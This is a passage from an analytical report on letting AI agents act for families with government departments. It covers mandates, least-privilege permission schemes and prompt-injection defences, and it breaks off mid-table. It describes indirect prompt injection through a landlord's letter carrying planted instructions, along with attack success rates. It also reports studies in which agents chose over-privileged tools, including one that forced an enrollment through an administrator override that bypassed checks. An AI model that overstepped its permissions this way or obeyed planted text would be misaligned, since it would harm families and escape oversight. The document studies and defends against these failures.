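The family's agent receives s₀, adds the two restrictions, and passes on the three texts with only the last seal, s₂. If the second agent deletes "until 5 August", it needs the seal s₁, which matches the shorter text, and it cannot recover s₁ from s₂. The municipality knows k, so it can recompute the whole chain and will notice any change. The second agent can add its own restrictions but cannot remove the family's.

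Checking a macaroon requires the secret key, and anyone who has that key can also issue new tokens. If four departments shared one key, each could forge permissions for the other three. They could instead use separate keys, or a later variant of the design that needs only a public key to check a token. Neither option forces an agent to narrow the permissions it passes on, so a careless agent can pass on s₀ unchanged and give the second agent every permission the first one had.

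### The European wallet

The European Union's digital identity wallet might be a natural place to keep mandates. The wallet is an app that holds official credentials, such as proof of identity or a driving licence, and EU law requires every member state to offer one by about the end of 2026. MolTrust notes that the wallet aligns with a common data model for credentials and uses OpenID protocols, which build on OAuth. Developers could probably express a limited, revocable mandate in it.

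However, EU law does not yet let anyone use the wallet to appoint an AI agent. The 2024 regulation that created it defines a user as a person or organisation, or a natural person representing one of them, which excludes software. The regulation does provide for credentials that prove a power to represent someone else, so a woman could show that she acts for her elderly father. The wallet's owner must also approve each release of data. An agent could tell the parent which credential the municipality needs, but the parent would have to open the wallet and share the credential.

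This will matter most to people who move between countries. If the family moved from Lisbon to Tallinn, a Portuguese register would have no duty to recognise an Estonian agent code, and the EU's exchange for official documents still lacks a common way to handle mandates. For some time, delegation to agents is likely to work only within countries that build it themselves.

### What a citizen cannot authorise

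A mandate can pass on only the authority its grantor has. The parent is entitled to see their own tax record, claim a benefit and apply for a school place, and can let an agent help with all of these. But the parent cannot authorise the benefits agency to use the family's rent details to check the landlord's tax return, or the municipality to ignore its own admission rules. Departments get those powers from legislation, and a mandate cannot substitute for it.

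People use "consent" for two different things. One is an instruction, such as "ask the tax office this question for me". The other is a legal basis for processing personal data. EU data protection law requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, and it accepts consent as one only if people can refuse without suffering for it. It warns that they often can't when the other party is a public authority. For example, a parent who needs housing benefit to pay the rent is not free to refuse the income check.

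The benefits agency should therefore rely on a law that lets it check incomes, and treat the mandate as evidence that the parent asked for the check. Under such a law, a parent who withdraws the mandate stops the agent, but the agency can still finish assessing the claim. If the transfer relied on consent instead, a parent who withdrew it could leave the agency with a half-assessed claim and no right to use the income figure. In either case, a parent who does not want an agent must be able to get the same benefit without one.

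If citizens can easily authorise an agent to fetch their records, other people can more easily demand that they do so. Today, a landlord who wants to see an applicant's tax assessment has to ask for a copy, and many applicants would find the request odd. If every tenant had an agent that could fetch the assessment in seconds, landlords might start to expect it, and an applicant who refused would lose the flat to someone who agreed. The tax office could not detect this pressure from the mandate, which would be valid every time. British law already makes it an offence to require people to obtain certain records about themselves, such as criminal records, as a condition of a job. Governments that introduce mandates may need similar bans, or could refuse to send sensitive answers to anyone except another department.

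### Granting too much, or being unable to grant anything

A list of 191 permissions lets an accountant's client be precise, but few families will read one. If each of the four departments offered a list like that, the parent would be tempted to tick "all". *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app. Phones have since started to ask for a permission when an app needs it, which is easier to understand but interrupts people more often.

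Governments could offer ready-made mandates instead. A "moving house" mandate might include only the eight reads and actions in the moving-house table, so that most parents could accept it as it stands. But officials would have to write it in advance, so it would fit unusual combinations of needs no better than the life-event services that Ilves and his colleagues criticise. A sensible compromise would be to start everyone with a small standard mandate and have the agent request additions one at a time, with a reason for each.

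Other people cannot manage mandates at all. Someone with dementia may not understand what they are granting, and someone without a digital identity cannot sign a mandate. Estonia's representation rules help in some of these cases by letting an adult child act for an elderly parent. If that child uses an AI agent, the authority passes from the parent to the child, then to the software. Mandates need a field that states whether the recipient may pass authority on, and the default for a vulnerable person's mandate should probably be no.

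Coercion is harder to detect because the signature is genuine. A violent partner who controls the household's phones can make the other adult sign a mandate, then use an agent to track that person's benefit claims or find their new address. A department can reduce the harm by telling people about their active mandates through a channel the partner is less likely to control, such as a meeting with a caseworker, and by never releasing a protected address to an agent. Departments also need to keep offices and telephone lines open for people in this position and for those who dislike the technology.

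### An agent that officials cannot inspect

The comparison with an accountant has limits, because a client can sue an accountant who files a false return and a professional body may expel her. In slides for a 2026 workshop, Zoltán Précsényi, a privacy director, notes that AI agents have some of the characteristics of a legal subject but no legal capacity, and lists a "digital power of attorney" as missing. Until legislators create one, a mandate for software is closer to permission to use a tool, and the parent may have to answer for what it does.

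A mandate also gives the department no information about the quality of the agent, and an authorised agent may still fill in a form badly. The provider of a commercial assistant might have instructed it to steer users towards a paid service, or to skip documents to save money, and the benefits agency would not see those instructions.

Delegation reduces officials' need to inspect the model. If the tax office checks each request against the mandate and returns only a yes or no, it doesn't have to know how the agent reasons. The municipality can refuse to release the old school place until its own records show that the new school has confirmed, whatever the agent believes. In this respect, a department can treat the agent like a member of the public, whose state of mind it can't inspect either.

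That works best for requests with few valid answers. It works less well when the agent must use judgement, such as in deciding which benefit to claim or how to describe a disability. The form may be complete and within the mandate, but the family may still lose money because the agent chose the wrong benefit. Certification would help. Officials could test agents on invented cases and admit those that complete them accurately, as in the licensing schemes that Jordan and colleagues favour. They would have to repeat the tests whenever a provider changed its model, which could be every few weeks.

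### When everybody's agent applies at once

Agents make it easy to submit applications, so a department may receive far more than it can handle, which some people call agentic flooding. Parazzoli and Monge expect competition for officials' time. This would come from two kinds of extra work, which call for different responses.

Suppose 10,000 households in a region are entitled to housing benefit, but only 6,000 claim it. If agents persuade the others to apply, the agency gets 4,000 more claims, an increase of two-thirds. Its staff may struggle, but the benefit is meant for these households. The government should pay for the extra work and benefits, because relying on eligible people to give up waiting is a poor way to control spending.

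Appeals are more awkward. Suppose the agency refuses 1,000 claims a year and only 50 people appeal because writing the letter takes an evening. If an agent can write it in a minute, perhaps 800 people will appeal. Some of them will be owed money they would previously have lost. Others will have no case, but an official will still have to read their letters, and everyone will wait longer.

Mandates help with part of this. Because every submission carries a real person's code, the agency can reject duplicates, allow only one open appeal per decision, and stop a company from filing in the names of people who never asked. With an open web form, one operator can pose as a thousand applicants. But if 800 people each file one authorised appeal, they have broken no rule, and the agency has no good reason to turn them away.

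A fee would reduce the number of appeals, mostly by discouraging people who can't afford it. The agency would do better to give clearer reasons for each refusal, so that an agent can tell its principal when an appeal is hopeless, and to correct simple errors before they lead to appeals. It could also use AI to sort the letters, provided an official still decides the cases. People who pay for a better agent would still have an advantage. If those agents win more appeals on the same facts, the government will have a strong reason to offer a good one for free, with the same mandates and limits as any other.

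## Can the smallest sufficient permission be worked out?

The mandate for the family's move fits into a short table because its author knew every step beforehand. Narrow requests also depend on knowing in advance what is needed. The tax office cannot offer a yes-or-no check on income until somebody has established that the benefit claim needs nothing more. An official can work this out by hand for one familiar claim, but it is less clear that any person or software can do so for whatever a citizen might ask.

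Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the rule of least privilege informally in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). According to Xu (2026) in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Fred Schneider argued in a formal treatment in 2003 that the smallest sufficient permission is not computable in general.

Organisations rarely come close to following the rule even with ordinary software. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's finding that accounts on cloud systems used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site where programmers store code.

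Agents make the problem harder because their steps are harder to predict. A payroll program takes the same steps every month, so an administrator can watch it for a year and remove the permissions it never uses. But the family's agent may not learn that the flat is sublet until it reads the tenancy agreement. In that case the benefits agency wants a letter from the head landlord, and nobody will have listed a permission to get one.

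Permissions can also combine to cause harm. Parisel (2026) points out in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that each one may look harmless when reviewed alone. For example, an agent with permission to change a postal address at one department and order a benefits letter at another could send a family's letters to a stranger.

### Five levels of permission

A "tool" is any function an agent can call, such as a search of the school register. In their review *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that a system should authorise each call when the agent makes it, instead of trusting the agent broadly at the start. The single call is one of five levels at which a designer can limit a permission.

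| Level | Limit in the family's move | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | While arranging the school place, the agent sees the municipality's tools but not the tax office's | It uses a visible tool at the wrong moment |
| Single call | The municipality refuses to release the old place until the new school has confirmed | It applies for the wrong child |
| Arguments (the details in a call) | The application must name the daughter and one school | The reply contains more than the agent needs |
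| Data returned | The school record arrives without the note about her learning difficulty | The agent passes the rest to someone else |
| Sub-agent | The admissions agent may apply for the new place but not give up the old one | It keeps the daughter's data afterwards |

Much of the software for building agents stops at the first level. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited three popular toolkits. All three let a developer choose which tools the agent sees, but by default none of them checks each call and its arguments before running it. A municipality that relied on these defaults could hide the tax tools and still let the agent withdraw any child from any school.

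Researchers have built prototypes for the other levels. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes software that rewrites an agent's calls to remove personal data the tool doesn't need. For sub-agents, *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) proposes a limit on authority for the whole task, which the software sets before the agent reads any outside text. A sub-agent can receive only authority that falls within that limit.

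At every level, an agent can hold a permission for too long even if each use of it was proper. *CreepScope* (2026) separates how long a permission lasts from whether each use is proper. If the agent can still query the tax office a week after the benefit claim, its permission is too broad, even if the question it can ask is narrow.

### Fixed roles

The simplest way to set a scope is to define a role, such as "moving-house assistant", and give every agent in that role the same permissions. Officials can read the list of permissions, lawyers can check it, and it applies in the same way every day.

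But the role has to cover every family that moves, including those with a custody order, a disabled child or a business registered at home, so most families would never use most of its permissions. Noyan raises the same objection to roles for companies' agents in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* and proposes keeping the role only as an upper limit. A classifier would then select the permissions for each task, and a separate list would ban dangerous combinations.

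Ready-made packages for agents have the same weakness. *SkillScope* (2026) checked 68,312 "skills", which are bundles of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. It confirmed that 6,590 of them, about one in ten, could take actions beyond the user's task.

### Permissions computed from the request

A more ambitious approach derives the scope from the citizen's own words. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Beyond OAuth* with a system called PAuth. A detailed token can state an amount and a recipient in advance, but they argue that this does not help when a value only emerges during the task, as in "pay a quarter of my balance". PAuth works like this:

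1. The user signs the text of the task, and every server involved receives it.
2. On each server, a language model translates the text into a short program in a restricted language.
3. Conventional software works out from the program exactly which call that server should expect, and under what conditions.
4. Whenever a server returns a value, it signs the value together with a record of how it arose.
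5. The next server recomputes the expected call from the signed values. If the agent's call differs, the server asks the user.

In the benefit claim, the tax office would sign the family's income of €31,200, and the benefits agency would question a claim that gave any other figure. PAuth could not check the rent this way, because the landlord has no server to sign it.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 simulated tasks involving banking, travel, shopping and office work. When the instructions specified every detail, all 100 tasks ran without a further question to the user. With the original wording, 71 did. The instructions for the other 29 had gaps, such as telling the agent to add a colleague to "the necessary channels". PAuth also stopped all 634 calls that departed from the task and referred them to the user.

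In one of the tasks, a user has moved, like the family, and asks the agent to update an address at the bank, redirect the rent to a new landlord, and return $10 to a friend. The user doesn't say who the friend is, so PAuth allows the refund only to the account listed in the bank's signed records as the sender of the $10.

The perfect score is partly due to the test, since the researchers had filled the gaps in the tasks' wording themselves. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were favourable. The parent's request leaves out the new address, the moving date and the name of the school. An agent could add these and ask the parent to confirm the longer text, but the parent would have to read it carefully.

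Privacy is a bigger obstacle for a government. Every server reads the whole request, so the tax office would learn about the school transfer and the school would learn about the benefit claim. Sharma and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because a server can't check a call against a task it hasn't received. A government could reduce the problem by having the parent sign a separate text for each department, although any condition that spans two departments would have to appear in both texts.

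Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) take a less demanding approach in *MiniScope*, which relies on the permissions that services already publish. The agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make, and a solver looks for the cheapest set of permissions that covers them:

minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), so that at least one chosen permission covers each planned call

Here x(v) is 1 if the solver chooses permission v and 0 if not, and cost(v) is the number of different calls that v allows. Suppose the agent wants to look up school places and apply for one. The municipality offers a "look up" permission that allows 2 calls, an "apply" permission that allows 3, and a "manage school records" permission that allows 12 and includes the other two. The solver chooses the first two, because their total is 5 rather than 12, and asks the parent to approve them once, for this session or permanently.

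The test used invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. When language models chose the permissions instead of the solver, commercial models reached 70–83% of the optimum and open models reached 20–34%. MiniScope added at most 7% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation 18% to 60% of the time, depending on the type of user.

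MiniScope does not check arguments, so permission to apply for a school place would cover any child and any school. It also finds the smallest permission for the agent's plan, and that plan may fetch more data than the task needs. If the agent plans to fetch both tax records when a yes-or-no answer would do, the solver will find the smallest permission for fetching both.

### Permissions that grow and shrink

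Other researchers give up on computing one scope for the whole task and adjust the agent's permissions as it works. In *AgenTRIM*, Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026) sort an agent's tools before use into low risk, which normally means those that only read, and high risk, which means those that change something. At each step the agent proposes what to do next:

- If it proposes only reading, it can use all the low-risk tools.
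- If it proposes only changes, it can use just the tools it has named, and a second language model must approve each call. That model sees a short summary of progress, not the agent's own reasoning.
- If it proposes both, it gets the low-risk tools and has to ask again for the others.

Betser and colleagues tested this on 97 office, banking and travel tasks and on 629 versions with planted instructions. It blocked most attacks, and the agent still completed its work. The protected agent took about 1.85 times as long as an unprotected one and cost twice as much.

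The default division into reading and changing suits an office better than a government. At every reading step, the family's agent could open both adults' tax assessments and the daughter's school record, because opening them changes nothing. Betser and colleagues let the designer relabel tools, but a department would have to label many reads as high risk. The agent would then need approval more often, which would make the method somewhat less flexible.

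Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege", in which an agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more, up to a limit set by its owner. Each loan expires, and every minute of it uses up part of a budget that slowly refills. The idea of budgeting access goes back to a 2004 proposal to give American intelligence staff a limited supply of "risk tokens" for opening documents.

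The price per minute is s · Σ(h · w), where w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. h rises when the agent keeps asking for permissions, and s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of powers. In the worked example, an agent repairing a program first borrows read access at 1.5 units a minute. Six minutes later it adds write access, which brings the total to 14 units a minute, and it returns both after another six minutes. This costs 93 units (6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14), whereas borrowing both from the start for 20 minutes would have cost 240.

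The main forbidden combination is reading untrusted text, holding sensitive data, and changing or sending something outside, all in one session. The family's agent reads a tenancy agreement that a stranger wrote, sees the adults' income and files a claim, so the rule would block it from filing after it had done the reading. Parkinson and colleagues recognise that legitimate work will run into this rule, and suggest an exception approved by the owner or a trusted step that cleans the data for a separate session. The threshold question would also help, because the tax office sends its answer straight to the benefits agency and the agent never sees the income.

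Elastic least privilege is only a design so far. Its numbers come from a short simulation with parameters chosen to illustrate the design, and nobody has shown that agents would economise as intended.

### Agents that reach for the stronger tool

If agents reliably chose the weakest tool that would do the job, departments would have less need for any of these systems. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. They wrote 544 scenarios, each with a task and six simulated tools. Three of the tools had modest privileges and three had more than the task required. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that any of the six could complete the task alone, so an agent never needed a more powerful tool.

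The first call to each modest tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and the second succeeded. An agent had five turns. The researchers counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three modest ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in 5 scenarios, after trying one modest tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

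One case closely resembles the daughter's school transfer. A small model had to enrol a student in a biology course, and the student had met all the requirements. The normal enrolment tool returned an error saying that it was briefly unavailable and that the model should retry. Instead, the model used an administrator's tool that forced the enrolment through and bypassed every check. The student got the right course, so nobody looking only at the outcome would have noticed the bypass.

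In the government scenarios, the rate ranged from 3.2% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 58.7% for Qwen3-8B. Several models did about as badly on government tasks as they did overall, and DeepSeek-v3.2 did slightly worse, so the evidence is weak for Yang and colleagues' suggestion that models are more cautious in government and healthcare.

Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. It cut the rate from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model but raised it from 50.4% to 60.7% in another. Instructing models to prefer weaker tools helped somewhat, but less once tools began to fail. Training aimed specifically at the problem reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%, with little loss of general ability.

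In a follow-up on the same scenarios, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested part of the elastic proposal by showing agents how powerful each tool is. This cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, but on most models it mainly delayed them until the ordinary tools had failed. Combined with an instruction to use the least privilege, it raised the share of scenarios completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1% in the best case.

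Newer models will probably do better, and the best models in Yang's test already did much better than the worst. But a department cannot choose which model a citizen brings. The municipality's simplest protection is to offer no agent an administrator's override.

### When there is more than one smallest permission

Yang and colleagues discarded scenarios in which it was unclear which tool had more privilege. Xu investigated how often this is unclear for real permissions, using tables that Google and Microsoft publish for developers. Google's tables cover 23,852 functions in 517 services and list the permissions that would authorise each function. Microsoft's table for Graph, the interface to its office products, links 919 permissions to the functions they allow.

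Xu compared permissions only by what they let their holder do. One set of permissions is smaller than another if the second allows everything the first does and something more. A set is sufficient if it covers the whole task, and minimal if no smaller set is sufficient. A task may have several minimal sets, each of which allows something the others don't.

The tasks came from the structure of the tables, for example all the functions that deal with one kind of record. On Graph, more than one minimal set of permissions existed for 29.8% of 493 tasks for work accounts, 30.7% of 450 tasks for applications acting on their own, and 33.3% of 24 tasks for personal accounts. On Google, the figure was 3.2% of 2,822 tasks.

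Xu attributes the difference to how the companies divide up their permissions. Google's are mostly finer and nest inside one another, so one is usually the smallest. Microsoft's overlap more, so the choice is often between a broad permission over a small area and a specialised one that extends into other areas.

The benefit step could produce the same problem. Suppose the agent only needs to check whether the family's joint income is below the limit, and two departments each offer a permission that includes that.

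| Operation | "Read tax records" | "Manage benefit claims" |
|---|---|---|
| Check joint income against the limit | Yes | Yes |
| Read both adults' full assessments | Yes | No |
| Read assessments from earlier years | Yes | No |
| Change the family's claim | No | Yes |
| Withdraw the family's claim | No | Yes |

Each permission allows three operations, and neither set of operations contains the other. A partner who wants to keep a second job private would rather let the agent manage claims than read tax records. A parent who cannot pay the rent without the benefit would prefer the agent to read tax records, because then it cannot withdraw the claim by mistake. Someone has to decide which of these harms is worse before the smaller permission can be calculated.

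Scoring the permissions for risk does not remove that decision. Microsoft gives most of its permissions a privilege level from 1 to 4, but in the two larger groups of tasks, both permissions had the same level in 67.4% and 74.4% of the competing pairs. In one such pair, one permission allowed 355 functions and the other allowed 11. Xu also compared the permissions in each pair on four measures: how many functions they allowed, how many of those changed something, how many services they reached, and whether they included administrative powers. At least two of the measures gave different results for which permission was smaller in 28.7% of Google's pairs and 15.7–23.4% of those in Microsoft's two larger groups.

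Xu then asked six leading models to choose from a list the permission that gave the least extra authority. They chose a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, far better than the agents in Yang's test, which had to notice the issue for themselves. Yet in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good as the chosen one on all four measures and better on at least one. A benchmark that checked only for minimality would give these models nearly full marks.

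These percentages describe the published tables, not how often agents encounter the problem in practice, because Xu generated the tasks instead of observing real ones. Most tasks did have a single smallest answer, even on Graph. MiniScope would also return an answer for the others, but it would use its cost formula to choose one and not report that there had been a choice. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permission.

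A department can often do better by creating a smaller permission. Both permissions in the table above include the income check, which is the threshold question from the family's mandate, so a third that allowed only this check would be smaller than either. Somebody at the tax office has to decide to offer it, and software that selects from existing permissions can't make that decision.

### The cost of saying no

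Security researchers tend to count the harmful calls they block. A public service also has to count blocked legitimate calls, because a family that an agent cannot help will go to a government office in person.

Small error rates add up over a long task. If agents were wrongly refused 2% of the time at each of the eight steps in the moving-house table, about 15% of families would face at least one wrongful refusal (1 − 0.98⁸). In a region with 10,000 moves a year, that would be about 1,500 families, and officials would spend about 750 hours sorting out their cases at half an hour each. The 2% is invented, but a department could easily measure its own rate.

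Delay can cost the family money too. Where a benefit is paid from the date of the claim, a refusal that takes two weeks to resolve could cost them two weeks' rent support. The agency can prevent this by recording the date of the claim before it checks the agent's permission to fetch evidence. A refusal would then delay the payment without reducing it.

Overly narrow scopes can also make a system less secure, because they lead people to approve more requests without reading them. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of its coding agent's permission prompts, although many of those requests were probably reasonable. The agents in Yang's test turned to stronger tools when weaker ones failed, and a citizen's agent that is repeatedly refused might ask for the parent's password.

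Refusals that state a reason would help with this. The agent should retry after "the register is down, try again in five minutes", get a second mandate after "this mandate does not cover the partner", and book an appointment after "a caseworker must decide". If all three produce the same error message, the agent has to guess which response is needed. In the elastic design, a refusal includes the reason and, where one exists, a less demanding alternative.

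### From office software to government

Most of this evidence comes from simulated email, calendars, banking and programming. It shows that software can calculate a narrow scope when the request is complete and the services' functions are well described. It also gives governments good reason not to let the agent choose its own tools, because the same mistakes are likely wherever an agent can choose between an ordinary procedure and an override.

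The results are much less informative about whether a permission is legally sufficient, because in the tests a tool was good enough if it completed the task. A benefits agency may have to see particular evidence even when a simple yes would answer the question, or may have no right to see evidence that would be useful. Software can account for such rules only after someone has written them down, and officials and courts sometimes disagree about what the rules mean.

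Asking the user, the usual way to resolve uncertainty, also works less well in government. PAuth and MiniScope do this, which makes sense for the user's own email, but the parent cannot approve the release of the partner's income data or waive the municipality's admission rules. Some questions would have to go to the partner or an official, who may take days to answer, and none of these tests measured that delay.

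Departments have one advantage over Microsoft and Google, because many of their procedures are repetitive and already defined in law. A tax office that answers a few fixed questions for housing benefit can work out the smallest sufficient permission much more easily than a company whose customers may ask for anything. The office could publish a table of its permissions and run Xu's comparison on it without using any citizen's data.

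Finding out what real requests need would be harder. A benefits agency could take a few hundred closed housing claims, have caseworkers mark the data and actions each one required, and compare their answers with the scopes the software proposed. It could then count the unnecessary records the software would have opened and the families who would have had to go to the counter because the scope was too narrow. Estonia's planned test of one complete service process would be a good opportunity for this.

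## Do the limits hold when an agent errs or is misled?

Even an agent with only the permissions it needs can do harm. For the benefit claim, the parent uploads a letter in which the landlord confirms the rent. Suppose the letter also contains a request, addressed to AI systems, for the household's tax and school details, along with a new bank account number for the rent, and the agent treats both as part of its task. Some housing benefit schemes pay landlords directly, so the new account number could divert money.

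How much the agent can now do depends on its access. Under "narrow requests" in the table, the benefits agency runs the agent, which sends fixed questions over an exchange. Under "citizen's mandate", the parent's own agent works within the mandate for the family's move.

| What the misled agent could do | Broad access | Narrow requests | Citizen's mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send out both adults' tax assessments | Yes | No, because it never receives them | No, because it never receives them |
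| Ask about a different family | Yes | Yes, one fixed question at a time | No, because the token names the two adults |
| Put a false rent or bank account in the claim | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the parent notices before signing |
| Pass on files the parent has uploaded | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Narrower permissions protect the tax assessments and, when combined with a mandate, other families. They do little to prevent a false claim or protect the uploaded files. An agent can get the claim wrong without an attacker, for example by misreading the rent. The files are a particular worry with a commercial assistant, which may also have access to the parent's email and years of saved documents, and no department's limits cover those.

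### How often planted text works

Researchers call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never talks to the agent. Agents can encounter it in material such as emails, documents and code repositories, according to Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who analysed a large public competition in such attacks. Indirect attacks tend to work better than direct ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of attacks that arrived through the chat, but against 3.77% of those in content it processed as an agent, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

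The best models have become hard to fool. The Decoder reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded only 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8, and that they never succeeded in a separate set of 129 browser scenarios. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists stealing private data and triggering unintended payments among the attacks attempted in Gray Swan's public competition, so the competition covers both requests in the landlord's letter.

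A score of zero still has to be read with care. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that, in its own alignment tests, "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, show how much the setting matters. VentureBeat reports that an attack failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attacks had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

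If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, 25 attempts would have produced at least one success more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.822²⁵). The actual figure was lower even after 200 attempts, so some cases must have resisted every attempt while others took only a few. If a service uses one agent for everybody, a dishonest landlord who finds a wording that works has probably found one that will work in the next claim too.

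*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect attacks, classified 19.6% of undefended runs as compromised. Some of the models it tested were several generations old. The rates in these tests vary so widely with the model, the setting and the attacker's persistence that none of them can serve as an estimate for a benefits agency.

### Why an instruction is a weak limit

A useful agent sometimes has to follow instructions in documents, so the simplest defence, telling it never to do so, would make it less useful. For example, if the benefits agency's guidance asks subtenants for a letter from the head landlord, the agent should get one. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue that the difference between helpful guidance and an attack depends on where the instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Agents have trouble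 establishing where an instruction came from.

A limit that exists only in the agent's instructions also sometimes fails. A guard that refuses 99% of forbidden requests may be good enough against accidents, but an attacker can keep looking for the other 1%. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast such a guard with the feature that stops a computer chip from running data as if it were a program, which engineers can build on because it works every time.

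A limit enforced by the receiving system doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. If the misled agent asks the tax office about a neighbour, the tax office compares the name with the mandate and refuses, even if the agent is convinced that it needs the answer.

The receiving system gets only the request, and a misled agent can send one that looks normal. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on CaMeL, a design that fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any outside text. A homeowner asked the agent to let a daughter into the house, using the ID number in a recent message. An attacker had added text containing a different number to that message. The agent followed its plan exactly and gave the attacker access.

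The bank account in the landlord's letter poses the same problem. The agent is right to submit the claim with the landlord's account number, but the number in the letter is wrong. A tighter permission would not help. The agency could instead take the number from a source the letter cannot affect, such as an account it has already verified for that landlord.

### Harmless permissions that leak data together

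The agent is allowed to read the daughter's school record to apply for her new school place, and to write a short explanation of the family's circumstances in the benefit claim. Each permission is reasonable, but together they could let the agent copy the note about her learning difficulty from the school record into the claim. It might do this because the landlord's letter misled it, or because it thinks the note will strengthen the claim.

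In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the term "permission laundering" for data losing its restrictions as it passes through a series of permitted steps. They cite a study that found 365 multi-tool vulnerabilities across 19 of 20 real agent applications.

One remedy is to control the order of the steps. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) combines signed, expiring permissions with a rule for each pair of tools. The rule allows an agent to use the second tool after the first, forbids that sequence, or marks it for audit. The municipality and the benefits agency could agree that no agent may submit a claim after it has opened a school record.

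This would stop the leak, but it would also stop an agent that had opened the record but put nothing from it in the claim. The list of rules also grows quickly, since 40 tools make 1,600 ordered pairs. Tracking where the data goes would be more precise.

### Labels that travel with the data

ChainCaps gives each piece of data a label that lists where it may go. A gateway between the agent and its tools keeps track of the labels, so the agent cannot edit them. In the family's case, the labels might be:

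- School record: the parent, the new school
- Tax figures: the parent, the benefits agency
- Landlord's letter: the parent, the benefits agency, the landlord

The gateway then works like this:

1. When the agent reads something, the gateway attaches the label for that source.
2. When the agent combines several things, the result may go only to destinations that all of them allow. A draft claim based on the tax figures and the letter may go to the parent or the benefits agency.
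3. If the agent adds a sentence from the school record, only the parent remains on all three lists.
4. Before anything leaves, the gateway compares the destination with the label. It will show this draft to the parent but will not send it to the agency.

The label of a result y is B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ), where x₁, …, xₖ are the inputs and Pass(t) is the widest label that tool t may give its output. An intersection can only remove destinations, so no series of summaries and rewrites can add a destination that an input lacked.

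Once the school record is in the agent's working memory, nobody can tell whether the note influenced a later sentence. Jiang and colleagues therefore assume that everything in memory influenced everything the agent writes. If the agent reads both the tax figures and the school record, it can't send anything to the agency or the school afterward, so the family gets neither the benefit nor the school place.

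Running the two applications in separate sessions solves this for the family. In the ChainCaps tests, clearing the memory's label between tasks reduced false alarms on difficult but legitimate work from 45% to 20%, a rate that would still create a lot of work for a benefits office.

Government also has to decide who runs the gateway. The tax office cannot apply the school's label to data it never sees, so the gateway has to sit between the agent and all four departments. That is practical for an agent the government runs itself. The company behind a parent's commercial assistant would have to agree to use the gateway, and the gateway would handle so much of the family's data that it would need strict limits of its own.

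### Rules that the agent cannot change

The labels above control where data may go. The landlord's letter shows why it also matters what untrusted text can cause an agent to do. Ji and colleagues address this with SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy sets what each program may do and the program cannot change that policy.

SEAgent first labels every tool by whether it reads or changes something, how sensitive the operation is, whether the results are personal, and whether anybody has checked them. As the agent works, SEAgent records in a graph which tools and agents have passed information to which others. Before each call, it checks the graph for forbidden paths, then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

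One rule blocks any path from unchecked outside material to a change of moderate or high sensitivity. It would stop the letter from diverting the rent, but it would probably also stop honest families from claiming, because every landlord's letter is unchecked outside material and every claim is a sensitive change. The tests produced two such false alarms, in which the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but a benefits agency can hardly do the same for letters from strangers.

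The agency could instead have a separate program read the letter and return only the rent as a number, which might be wrong but cannot contain an instruction.

SEAgent also allows any call that no rule forbids. A government would be wiser to block such calls until someone has considered them, as ChainCaps does with unknown destinations.

### What the tests found

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a third defence, AgentSandbox, which relies on isolation. One long-lived agent keeps the user's personal details and never communicates with outsiders. For each task, it starts a temporary agent that receives only the details it needs. Filters check what goes in and out.

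| Defence | Test | Successful attacks, without and with the defence | Useful work, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
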